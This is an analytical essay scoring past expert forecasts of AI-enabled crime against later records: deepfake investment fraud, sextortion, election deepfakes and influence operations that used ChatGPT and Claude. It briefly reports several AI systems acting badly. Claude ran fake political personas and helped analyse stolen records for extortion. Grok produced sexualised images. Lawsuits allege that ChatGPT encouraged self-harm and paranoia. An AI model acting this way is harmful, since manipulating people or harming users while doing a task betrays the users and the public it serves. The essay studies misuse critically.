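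AI-related investment fraud, a form of crime that the delegates did not describe, accounted for 4,356 complaints and $632 million, about 71% of all AI-related losses. Scammers use a celebrity's face and voice to advertise a fake investment, often a supposed AI trading system. The AI Incident Database's *Consumers* lists a worldwide network of such schemes under names like "Quantum AI". One advertisement from March 2026, catalogued in the database's *Deepfake technology*, reportedly used a deepfake of the broadcaster Lara Lewington and the name of the consumer champion Martin Lewis to promote Quantum AI. These schemes combine impersonation, the delegates' top-ranked crime, with snake oil, which they rated medium. Impersonation's lowest score was for profit, and these losses suggest that the delegates underrated how profitable it would be.

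Impersonation is also well ahead in the incident databases. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found fake audio, video or images in 179 of 346 AIID incidents from 2025, and that 107 of those 179 were frauds. Atherton describes impersonation for profit as the largest thread among the 108 entries added to the AIID between November 2025 and January 2026. The delegates had also expected interactive fakes to follow scripted ones, and an earlier roundup by Atherton includes criminal groups' use of live deepfakes.

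*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025 and notes that no regulator counts deepfakes, so there is nothing to check the trend against. Security companies publish growth rates, such as the 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud attempts in 2023 that Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* (2025) quotes, but they sell protection against such fraud.

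The FBI's figure could be too high, since some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer claimed to be selling it, not because he used it. The figure could also be too low. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, 4,356 complaints would represent about 90,000 victims. However, the research uses surveys from 2005 to 2017, and people who lose large sums are probably more likely to complain.

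The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI was involved, because total investment losses exceeded $8 billion. That may be true, but the gap between that total and the losses attributed to AI could also exist because most investment scammers didn't need AI.

Deepfakes had been in the news for more than a year by February 2019, so anyone who followed the news closely would have listed them as a threat. Ranking them above every other crime was a stronger prediction, and later events have supported it.

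### Driverless vehicles as weapons

There appears to be no recorded attack using a driverless vehicle as a weapon. In late 2025, Axios still described hacked cars driving themselves away as a possibility.

The delegates' concern came from the attacks of 2016 and 2017, when attackers drove vehicles into people in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York. Driverless cars would remove the need to recruit drivers, and one person might be able to send out several at once. The organisers acknowledged that an attacker would first have to override the cars' safety systems, which takes more skill than renting a van. Delegates still rated the attack as highly achievable.

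Terrorists have kept to the easier method of driving the vehicle themselves. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a rented pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The severity score combines how feasible a crime is with how much damage it does, but it doesn't account for whether criminals already have an easier way to do the same damage.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so an attack using one could still happen before 2034. So far, people have more often attacked the cars than used them as weapons. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several of them on fire.

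### Crimes against one person at a time

Stalking is the clearest example of a crime that the delegates marked down for its small scale. The organisers did not consider its damage minor, but explained that the delegates rated its harm as low because it was "inherently focused on single individuals". Greatrix also writes that it "could not operate at scale". Across the exercise, severe harm to one person tended to rank below lesser or vaguer harm to many.

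This reasoning is based on one offender who needs many victims. A crime can also spread when somebody gives many offenders an easy-to-use tool and each of them chooses one victim. One of the organisers came close to making this point in *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*, which quotes him on how easily people can share, repeat and sell digital crimes.

Sexual deepfakes spread in this way. None of the 20 descriptions mentions fake sexual images of real people, although a Reddit user had made the technique famous in late 2017 by putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. The harm scale can't directly explain the omission, because nobody rated this crime. But a search for large-scale threats would overlook this sort of crime, since each image humiliates one person.

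By August 2024 the victims were no longer mainly celebrities. *The Deepfakes We Missed* describes an outbreak of deepfakes in South Korea that reached more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. More than 80% of the identified suspects were themselves minors. UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok alone produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026.

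The delegates' record is mixed on sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images. They rated large-scale blackmail high, expecting AI to search people's data for secrets and write a threat to suit each victim. The criminal who used Claude to analyse stolen records in 2025 did something similar, but targeted organisations. The organisers also noted that AI could fabricate the evidence. In June 2023 the FBI warned that extortionists were doing this to individuals by turning ordinary photographs into explicit ones.

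The delegates rated the profit from blackmail as high and the harm as only average. For sextortion of young people, the profit appears low and the harm high. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. Complainants under 20 made 11,316 of them and lost about $115 each on average, compared with about $2,400 for those aged 60 or over. Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm. In February 2025 Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, killed himself after someone demanded $3,000 and threatened to share an AI-generated nude image of him.

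AI still plays a limited part in these crimes. In many of the 75,000 submissions, the criminals had real images or only pretended to have images, and AI-related cases made up 2% of the extortion complaints. The delegates were wrong about who would suffer most, but nobody has yet shown that AI causes most of the harm.

Stalking itself is harder to judge, because there is evidence that AI helps stalkers but not enough to show that it has made stalking much more common. About 3.5% of the harassment or stalking complaints the FBI received referred to AI, a higher share than for any other type of crime except investment fraud and malware. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) names both technology-facilitated violence and fraud as crimes for which people already use AI. In a case that reached court in 2025, a Massachusetts man had given chatbots a professor's personal details, including her home address, so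 that they would pose as her and invite strangers to visit. The UCL description mainly covers a different method, the use of software to track a person's location and activity.

### Forgery and fake reviews

Forgery ranked last for both harm and likelihood of success. The organisers pointed out that imitating a great painter's style on a screen is very different from making a physical object that would fool an auction house. There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI forgery fooling one.

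Their definition also included music, and cases of that kind soon followed. In 2023 a seller passed off AI-generated songs as leaked recordings by the singer Frank Ocean and made about C$13,000 from collectors. The same year, the writer Jane Friedman found books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and believed were AI-generated. A bigger case involved invented artists, though the deception lay mostly in faking their listeners. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties.

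The delegates underestimated how soon forgery would become easy, but they may have been right about its harm. Losses from known cases are small compared with those from investment fraud. The FBI's 63 AI-related complaints about copyright and counterfeiting involved about $10 million in losses.

Fake reviews seem similar. The delegates had expected each campaign to be small and local. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that some subscribers to the writing service Rytr had generated tens of thousands of reviews, though the agency set aside its order against the company in December 2025. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much such reviews cost shoppers in total.

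The medium rating for tricking face recognition is a clearer underestimate. Delegates rated its profit and harm below average because they thought it would mostly enable small crimes. The Chinese fraudsters animated photographs of people's faces to get past a government tax system and issued fake invoices worth about 500 million yuan, or $76 million.

### Concern or frequency

The organisers did not set out to predict how often each crime would occur. They called the results a snapshot of prevailing concerns and warned that some of those concerns might prove transient. They also described bias exploitation as "already widespread" and still reported a low rating for it, which would make no sense in a ranking by frequency. The ranking was therefore not wrong merely because a low-rated crime became common.

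The defence works less well for harm, which the delegates did rate. It also doesn't cover their reason for rating stalking low, because whether a crime against one person can spread to thousands of people is a factual question, and sexual deepfakes have shown that it can. The organisers suggested that others could use the ratings to decide where to direct effort and money, by looking for crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat. A police force that followed this advice would have found driverless vehicles on its list, but not fake nude pictures of schoolchildren.

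Attacks with driverless cars or on AI-controlled power grids could still happen before the ranking's horizon ends in 2034, which would support their high ratings. But later events cannot change the fact that the ranking left out people who have already been harmed.

News coverage probably influenced the delegates, as the organisers acknowledged. Vehicle attacks were recent, drones had closed Gatwick Airport two months earlier, and news broke during the workshop of a text generator that its makers considered too dangerous to release. Deepfake pornography had also been in the news, but the organisers did not publish a systematic record of the discussions, so there is no way to tell whether anyone raised it.

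### The Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro report of 2020

In March 2020, thirteen months after the UCL workshop, Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro held their own workshop. The participants included members of an international cybercrime task force, the International Criminal Court and Europol's advisory groups. The resulting report is dated 19 November 2020 (UNICRI, 2020). It separates crimes for which evidence already existed from those that the organisers only expected, but it does not rank them.

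Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol searched a large collection of suspicious files for traces of three popular machine-learning tools, to find out whether criminals were already building AI into malware. They found no malicious examples, but they did find criminals discussing AI on underground forums. One seller there offered a bot that imitated human listeners on Spotify so that customers could earn royalties. US prosecutors later accused Smith of using much the same method.

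The report anticipated crimes against individuals better than the UCL ranking did. In one scenario, criminals make sexually explicit material depicting a child and demand payment to keep it private, which fully matches what happened to Heacock. In another, criminals use automated phone calls in a friend's voice to pretend that the friend is stranded and needs money. The report also describes people ordering large numbers of ride-hailing cars to one place to block the streets. Hackers did this in Moscow in September 2022 through the Yandex taxi app, although the cars had human drivers and the attack needed no AI.

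Some of this advantage comes from length and timing. The report has dozens of pages of loosely connected ideas, which its organisers didn't have to rank, and they had an extra year of news to draw on. By then a search by the company Deeptrace had found about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol cited that figure, but they set aside non-consensual pornography and described the other malicious uses as "surprisingly few". They gave three reasons why criminals had been slow to adopt deepfakes, none of which would have deterred someone who wanted to humiliate a classmate: fakes are exposed quickly, good ones take skill, and older methods of making money work better.

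## 2019 to 2023: what AI laboratories expected from language models and what they later reported

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the text generator that made the news during the UCL workshop. GPT-2 is a language model, software that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can therefore continue any passage a user types in. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. It named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing.

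These were a company's expectations about its own product, not the results of a workshop. They are worth scoring because an AI company, unlike an army or a university, can often compare its expectations with what its users later did. But the list was not independent of the Oxford workshop, because Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Oxford report, also worked on OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release.

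### Watching the forums for GPT-2

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the largest in November. Meanwhile, its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people discussed misusing GPT-2 after it was announced, but less so by mid-May, and that they seemed to understand little about the technology. Staff found only a few explicit plans for misuse and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. When the largest version came out, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

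This was weak evidence that nobody was misusing the model. Once people had downloaded GPT-2, OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it, and state agencies are unlikely to plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged they could not rule out misuse by such groups, and knew several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2.

Tests of the model gave more cause for concern. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version. It also built a detector that recognised that version's text about 95% of the time, but did not consider this accurate enough to use alone. If one post in 100 is synthetic and a detector classifies both human and synthetic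 posts correctly 95% of the time, it will wrongly flag about five human posts for every synthetic one it catches.

GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages consistently. Solaiman and colleagues' best prediction was that this would encourage somebody to build a public interface for producing text at scale. Such a tool would let unskilled people misuse a model, but they could not say when it would appear. Seven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI began giving developers access to its next model, GPT-3, through an interface of this kind.

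All four misuses in OpenAI's 2019 list have since occurred, mostly with later models. OpenAI gave no dates, so none can be counted as late, but spam, impersonation and false news were also common long before GPT-2. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* gives GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power, and argues for releasing each system and learning from its use. As far as anyone can tell, that judgement on GPT-2 is fair. But OpenAI earns money by releasing models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its original warning was right about what better models would make possible.

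### Medical spam and racist role-play

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so it could see what customers asked the model to do. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the first two years. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with its programming model Codex, for malware. But the hundreds of actors it stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

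Spam was on the 2019 list, so OpenAI had foreseen that misuse but underestimated how common it would be. Racist role-play was not on the list. Incident databases would probably not record it either, since private chats rarely make the news, and only the company that runs the model is likely to know about it.

OpenAI had also expected propagandists to use GPT-3 for long, misleading articles like those people had written in earlier influence operations, so it limited the length of the model's answers. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater risk.

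Propagandists may still have wanted to use GPT-3 but been kept out by OpenAI's checks. OpenAI had kept a waiting list until shortly before it published these lessons, and it reviewed what customers planned to build. It also gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents that year, but the threat reports it began publishing in 2024 mostly describe selected cases.

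### The October 2021 workshop

While OpenAI was finding spam, it also helped organise a two-day workshop on propaganda in October 2021. Its partners were Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of the internet. Thirty experts on disinformation and machine learning attended. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) presented the results in January 2023 and named 23 participants. They included Yoel Roth, then responsible for site integrity at Twitter, and Connor Leahy, who as a student had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind. Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had chaired the Oxford workshop, also attended.

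The organisers sent participants a white paper in advance and continued their research for months afterwards. They stress that the report does not represent a consensus of the participants, so its predictions reflect the views of its six authors more than those of the participants.

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive attempt to sway an audience's opinions. They considered only text, because researchers had focused more on fake images and video, because synthetic text seemed especially hard to recognise, and because access to it was spreading quickly.

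Their central argument is about cost. Suppose a propagandist needs *n* posts and pays workers an hourly wage *w*. A worker can write *L*h posts an hour or review *L*r posts written by a model. Each model output costs *c* to produce, and a share *p* of the outputs is good enough to use. Then:

cost with human writers = *n* × *w* ÷ *L*h

cost with a model = (*n* ÷ *p*) × (*c* + *w* ÷ *L*r)

If running the model costs almost nothing, using it is cheaper than writing by hand whenever *L*r ÷ *L*h, the ratio of reviewing speed to writing speed, is greater than 1 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the share of outputs that are usable. To use invented numbers, a worker who earns $12 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour costs $1.20 per post. If the same worker can review 60 posts an hour, each review costs 20 cents. If one output in five is usable, each usable post costs $1.00, which is 20 cents less than a handwritten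 one. Better models raise *p* and so increase the saving.

Goldstein and colleagues had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but they gave no dates or probabilities for particular changes. They warned that their projections about the technology were not "explicit forecasts". One of their main unknowns was when an easy-to-use tool for generating text would become publicly available. OpenAI released such a tool, ChatGPT, in November 2022, before the report came out.

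### Seven predictions and the recorded cases

Goldstein and colleagues expected seven changes to the actors, behaviour and content of influence operations. The table gives a recorded case of each, then any evidence that the wider change has happened.

| Predicted change | Recorded case | Evidence of the wider change |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Posts defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, 2025 | None, because nobody has counted propagandists before and after |
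| Hired firms become more important | A Chinese company apparently working for provincial governments, reported June 2026 | Weak, because the trend began before the workshop |
| Campaigns become larger | A website with ties to Russia, from 2023 | Good, for that website |
| Existing tactics become cheaper | Translation, editing and automation of accounts, 2024 to 2026 | Probable, but operators don't publish their costs |
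| New tactics, such as personal chatbots | About 100 fake personas run with Claude, reported 2025 | Isolated cases |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | Iranian articles in real news outlets, reported October 2026 | Mixed |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Differently worded tweets from one prompt, reported February 2026 | Impossible to judge from operations that somebody discovered |

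Every prediction has a mechanism match, so the hit rate would be 100% if the report had set a horizon and it had passed. That figure would overstate the report's accuracy, because most of the predictions are about trends. Anyone who had followed the coverage of GPT-2 could also have predicted that propagandists would use the models, since OpenAI had named misleading news articles as a danger in 2019.

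Some of the detail in Goldstein and colleagues' report was more impressive. They described the Inside Syria Media Center, a website run by Russian military intelligence, whose invented journalists got articles into real publications. An editor became suspicious when these journalists plagiarised one another. Goldstein and colleagues argued that a language model would make plagiarism unnecessary by producing original articles in seconds. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that also used invented journalists, with the new addition of a language model. Its operators used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them.

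The report was less accurate about labour. It suggested that models would save propagandists from hiring real people, who might ask questions. Yet a Russian operation exposed in October 2026 recruited people in Latin America for a fake research centre, apparently without telling them who was behind it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be these employees' own research. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), drawing on one user's requests, describes Chinese "cyber special operations" that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

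Both operations also used ChatGPT for office work. The Russians mainly wrote internal reports to a superior, and the Chinese user, who had links to law enforcement, asked for help polishing status reports. This fits the prediction that existing work would become more efficient, but it is very different from personalised propaganda.

The case closest to the predicted chatbots comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that a commercial operator had used Claude to run about 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote replies and decided which posts each persona should like, share or ignore. None of the content went viral.

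### Cheaper propaganda and more effective propaganda

Propagandists can use AI without becoming more effective. The best independent evidence that AI can increase their output comes from DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In a 2025 study, Morgan Wack and colleagues found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after its operators began using OpenAI's technology in 2023. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

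Goldstein and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-3. In results published in 2024, about 24% of people who had read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47% of those who read real propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Both studies suggest that propagandists can use AI to produce more text without losing much quality. They don't show that AI-written text is more persuasive than existing human-written propaganda.

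Published figures on live influence operations mostly measure reach. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6, for an operation that prompts a policy response or a call for violence. Category 4 means mainstream media have picked up the material. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale in 2020, later joined OpenAI to investigate such operations. In its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI described five and rated none of them higher than Category 2. The table lists later cases.

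| Operation and date of OpenAI's report | Published reach | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", Russia, October 2025 | At most four retweets per post on its main X account; 50 YouTube videos averaging 5,100 views | 3, when first assessed in 2024 |
| "Nine emdash Line", China, October 2025 | Minimal, often only from its own accounts | 2 |
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina, February 2026 | Typically fewer than ten reactions per Facebook post; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
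| "No Bell", aimed at Africa, February 2026 | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Fish Food", Russia, February 2026 | Between 57 and more than 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | High 3 |
| Campaigns about data centres and tariffs, China, June 2026 | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia, August 2026 | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
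| "Dark Clark", aimed at Latin America, October 2026 | No audience figure in the published coverage | 5 |

OpenAI (2025) reported that views of the "Stop News" TikTok videos ranged from 87 to 63,300. It found no sign that anyone had shared the operation's YouTube videos further or that news media had cited them. It also found that the only replies to "Nine emdash Line" often came from other accounts in the same network.

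"Fish Food" comes closest to a controlled comparison. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six X accounts posted six of them. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from one with 827. Since the same model wrote the tweets at the same time, the difference in views probably had much more to do with the accounts than with the writing. A model makes posts cheaper, but the propagandist still needs an account that people follow or a newspaper that will print the article, and the cost calculation doesn't include this.

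"Dark Clark" has the highest rating, but it is poor evidence for the power of AI-written propaganda. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the people running Dark Clark use ChatGPT to create campaign material, although Antoniuk reports that they used it for some fake leaked documents.

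View counts are also the wrong measure of an operation that aims to silence someone. The Chinese user described operators who provoked a critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had filed the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account. If the user's description is accurate, the operation succeeded by reducing Hui's audience and did not need many people to see its own posts.

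### Election deepfakes

The 2021 workshop concentrated on text, so it missed many of the best-known political cases. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording was the reason. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won.

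*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, covers a broader sample of about 200 reported cases from January 2023 to March 2024. Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at 27% of cases, and many cases involved faking a person's likeness. These findings support the workshop's prediction that propagandists would use generative AI, but not its focus on text.

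The study's findings also differ greatly from OpenAI's 2022 account, in which spam and role-play stood out. The models had changed by then, but the evidence also came from a different source. Journalists are more likely to report a fake politician than an advertisement for ineffective pills, while a company sees both in its logs. Neither source shows what share of all misuse is political.

In the US midterm elections of 2026, much of the deceptive material came from the campaigns. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites the Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 AI-generated advertisements, on which more than $137 million had been spent, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated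 Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns.

Goldstein and colleagues had expected cheap text to attract new propagandists, but these advertisers were established campaigns that could already afford to reach voters. Their spending shows that they found AI material worth using, but there appears to be no published estimate of how many votes it changed.

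### What laboratories see and what they publish

Most of the evidence about these operations comes from OpenAI, which sells the tools involved and decides which cases to publish. It has reasons to favour cases where it banned accounts, which show that it is vigilant, and cases it rated as low impact, which suggest that its products do little harm. It does not publish how many operations it found and left out, so readers can't tell from the published cases how common such misuse is or whether it is growing.

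The conflict of interest is clearest in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of the campaign. It gave the activity the lowest rating on the scale, yet devoted a 14-page report to it. PC Gamer wrote that the operations had achieved "basically nothing". OpenAI did call the debate about data centres legitimate and said that the campaign had exploited existing concerns, but a reader who saw only the title could still conclude that China was behind the opposition to data centres.

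OpenAI can also see only what happens on its own services. In October 2025 the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had taken that report to another model, OpenAI might never have known that the campaign went ahead. The wider Chinese effort used models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers.

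OpenAI (2025) explains that it looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. This avoids punishing people for innocent requests, but even on its own services, OpenAI may miss someone who asks for one fake article and leaves.

OpenAI says it never claimed to see everything. It wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that "AI is only one part of the overall ecosystem", and it shares its findings so that others can strengthen their defences. It often admits that it cannot verify operators' claims of success. Operators have a motive to exaggerate, since many of these claims appear in reports to their bosses.

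Outsiders can check some of the findings. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI examined 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers listed by the institute said they were not affiliated with it. Their statements support OpenAI's account of the website, but outsiders can't confirm who ran the ChatGPT accounts because only OpenAI has those records.

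Other researchers test the models directly. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed, who worked on the tests, reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Researchers can find weak safeguards this way without a company's cooperation, but they can't tell how many people exploit those weaknesses.

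## 2022 to 2026: recorded harms that the exercises largely missed

Many of a workshop's scenarios can come true even if it missed most of what later went wrong. Finding the gaps requires starting from the incidents and checking which ones experts had described. Researchers have done this for AI developers, academics and companies that must warn their investors, but not for the threat workshops.

### What developers and researchers listed

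*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison of expected risks with incidents in the AIID. It uses two lists of risks, one from developers and one from researchers. The developers' risks came from model cards, the documents published with models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections were of no use, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The others contained 37,401 mentions of a risk, many of them copied. The researchers' list was the 967 risks that MIT's AI Risk Repository had gathered from 43 published frameworks. Both lists were compared with 869 AIID incidents recorded by January 2025.

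GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, extracted the risks from the cards and sorted the risks and the incidents into seven categories. It classified each item three times, and Rao and colleagues kept only the categories it assigned at least twice. In checks on small samples, the model matched human coders on 90% of cards when extracting risks and on 84% of risks when classifying them. People had already classified the 967 researchers' risks, and the model assigned the same category to 83% of them.

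| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the risks developers described involved bias and toxic content (44%, compared with 27% of incidents) or technical failures and limitations (37%, compared with 24%). Developers wrote mainly about faults they could see while building and testing a model. They hardly mentioned fraud and manipulation, which accounted for 15% of incidents.

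Rao and colleagues suggest that experts neglect malicious use because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. The threat workshops count against that explanation, since their participants spent most of their time on malicious use and correctly anticipated several kinds of it. But about half of the 869 incidents involved bias, toxic content or technical failure, which the organisers in Oxford and at UCL had largely excluded by asking only about attackers and criminals.

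Some of the gaps in the table are more reliable than others. When GPT-4o reclassified the researchers' risks, it moved 32 of them, about 3% of the list, from the categories people had chosen to malicious use. If it did the same with incidents, classification could account for most of the difference between 17% and 22%, before allowing for errors in the other direction. The gap between developers and incidents and the gap on socioeconomic harm are both far too large to explain this way.

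These shares are also not forecasts, since a researcher who writes about job losses or pollution isn't predicting that 18% of incidents will concern them. Because shares must add up to 100%, a wave of deepfake scams lowers the share of every other harm, even if those harms continue as before. Rao and colleagues call the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm forward-looking, because such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if the researchers had exaggerated the danger.

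Timing is a bigger problem for judging foresight. The model cards run up to July 2024 and many of the research frameworks are also recent, so much of this material postdates the incidents it is compared with. The comparison also includes no incidents after January 2025, so it leaves out much of the AIID's recent growth.

The mix of recorded incidents depends on the dataset. In *RiskNet* (2026), which is built from news reports, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18% of incidents, and fraud and manipulation make up 12%. In the AIID sample, fraud and political manipulation account for nearly all the malicious use, and almost none involves cyberattacks or weapons. The Oxford workshop's emphasis on cyberattacks is therefore much better supported by *RiskNet* than by the AIID sample.

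### Warnings with a date on them

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) largely solves the timing problem by using dated company filings. Companies listed in the United States must regularly disclose important risks to investors in these filings. The researchers checked whether the companies involved in 1,901 AI incidents had disclosed that type of risk beforehand. They used two language models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk. In a check on 100 incidents, the main model's agreement score with a human coder was 0.92, where 1 would be perfect.

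The companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 45% of the incidents. For half of the incidents, the companies disclosed it neither beforehand nor in the next filing. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk in 93% of its cases, which mostly involved driver assistance, and Meta in 41%.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies would have warned of 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Companies actually warned of 62% and 1%, so luck doesn't explain why they hardly ever mentioned harms to society.

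Ignorance probably doesn't explain it either. Companies must by law disclose what might matter to an investor, and a harm spread across the public seldom leads to a lawsuit or a fine. The study therefore measures what companies had a reason to write down, which may be much less than they foresaw. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The result is still relevant to the workshops because their organisers also decided in advance whose losses would count.

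### Incidents involving generative AI

The workshops' interest in attackers looks better justified when only incidents involving generative AI are counted, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. For their 2025 study, Li and colleagues filtered the AIID and the AIAAIC repository by hand and found 499 such incidents. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of them, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms and every contributing failure.

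Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. Developers' collection and use of data contributed to 86, and people's undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80. Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, contributed to 56. An earlier study of 639 incidents, covering all kinds of AI, found mostly unintended harm. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself, which makes it easy to imitate people and invent evidence.

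In most of the 499 incidents, the people harmed had not been using the system. They included people whose faces appeared in a deepfake and editors who received AI-written submissions. Several magazines received so many of these submissions that they had to close their submission pages. The Oxford report had described bots overwhelming an online service as a deliberate attack, but the people who overwhelmed the magazines mostly wanted to be published.

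One weakness of the coding is that the researchers assumed the worst when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded the case as though the advice had been wrong. This assumption affects their figures for harm more than those for malicious use.

Even among generative AI incidents, about 60% did not involve malicious use. Unlike sexual deepfakes, which the UCL list left out, four other kinds of harm often have no culprit.

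### Chatbots and vulnerable users

On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. As Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and has helped users plan mass shootings. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

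These are allegations. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that "no system can be perfect".

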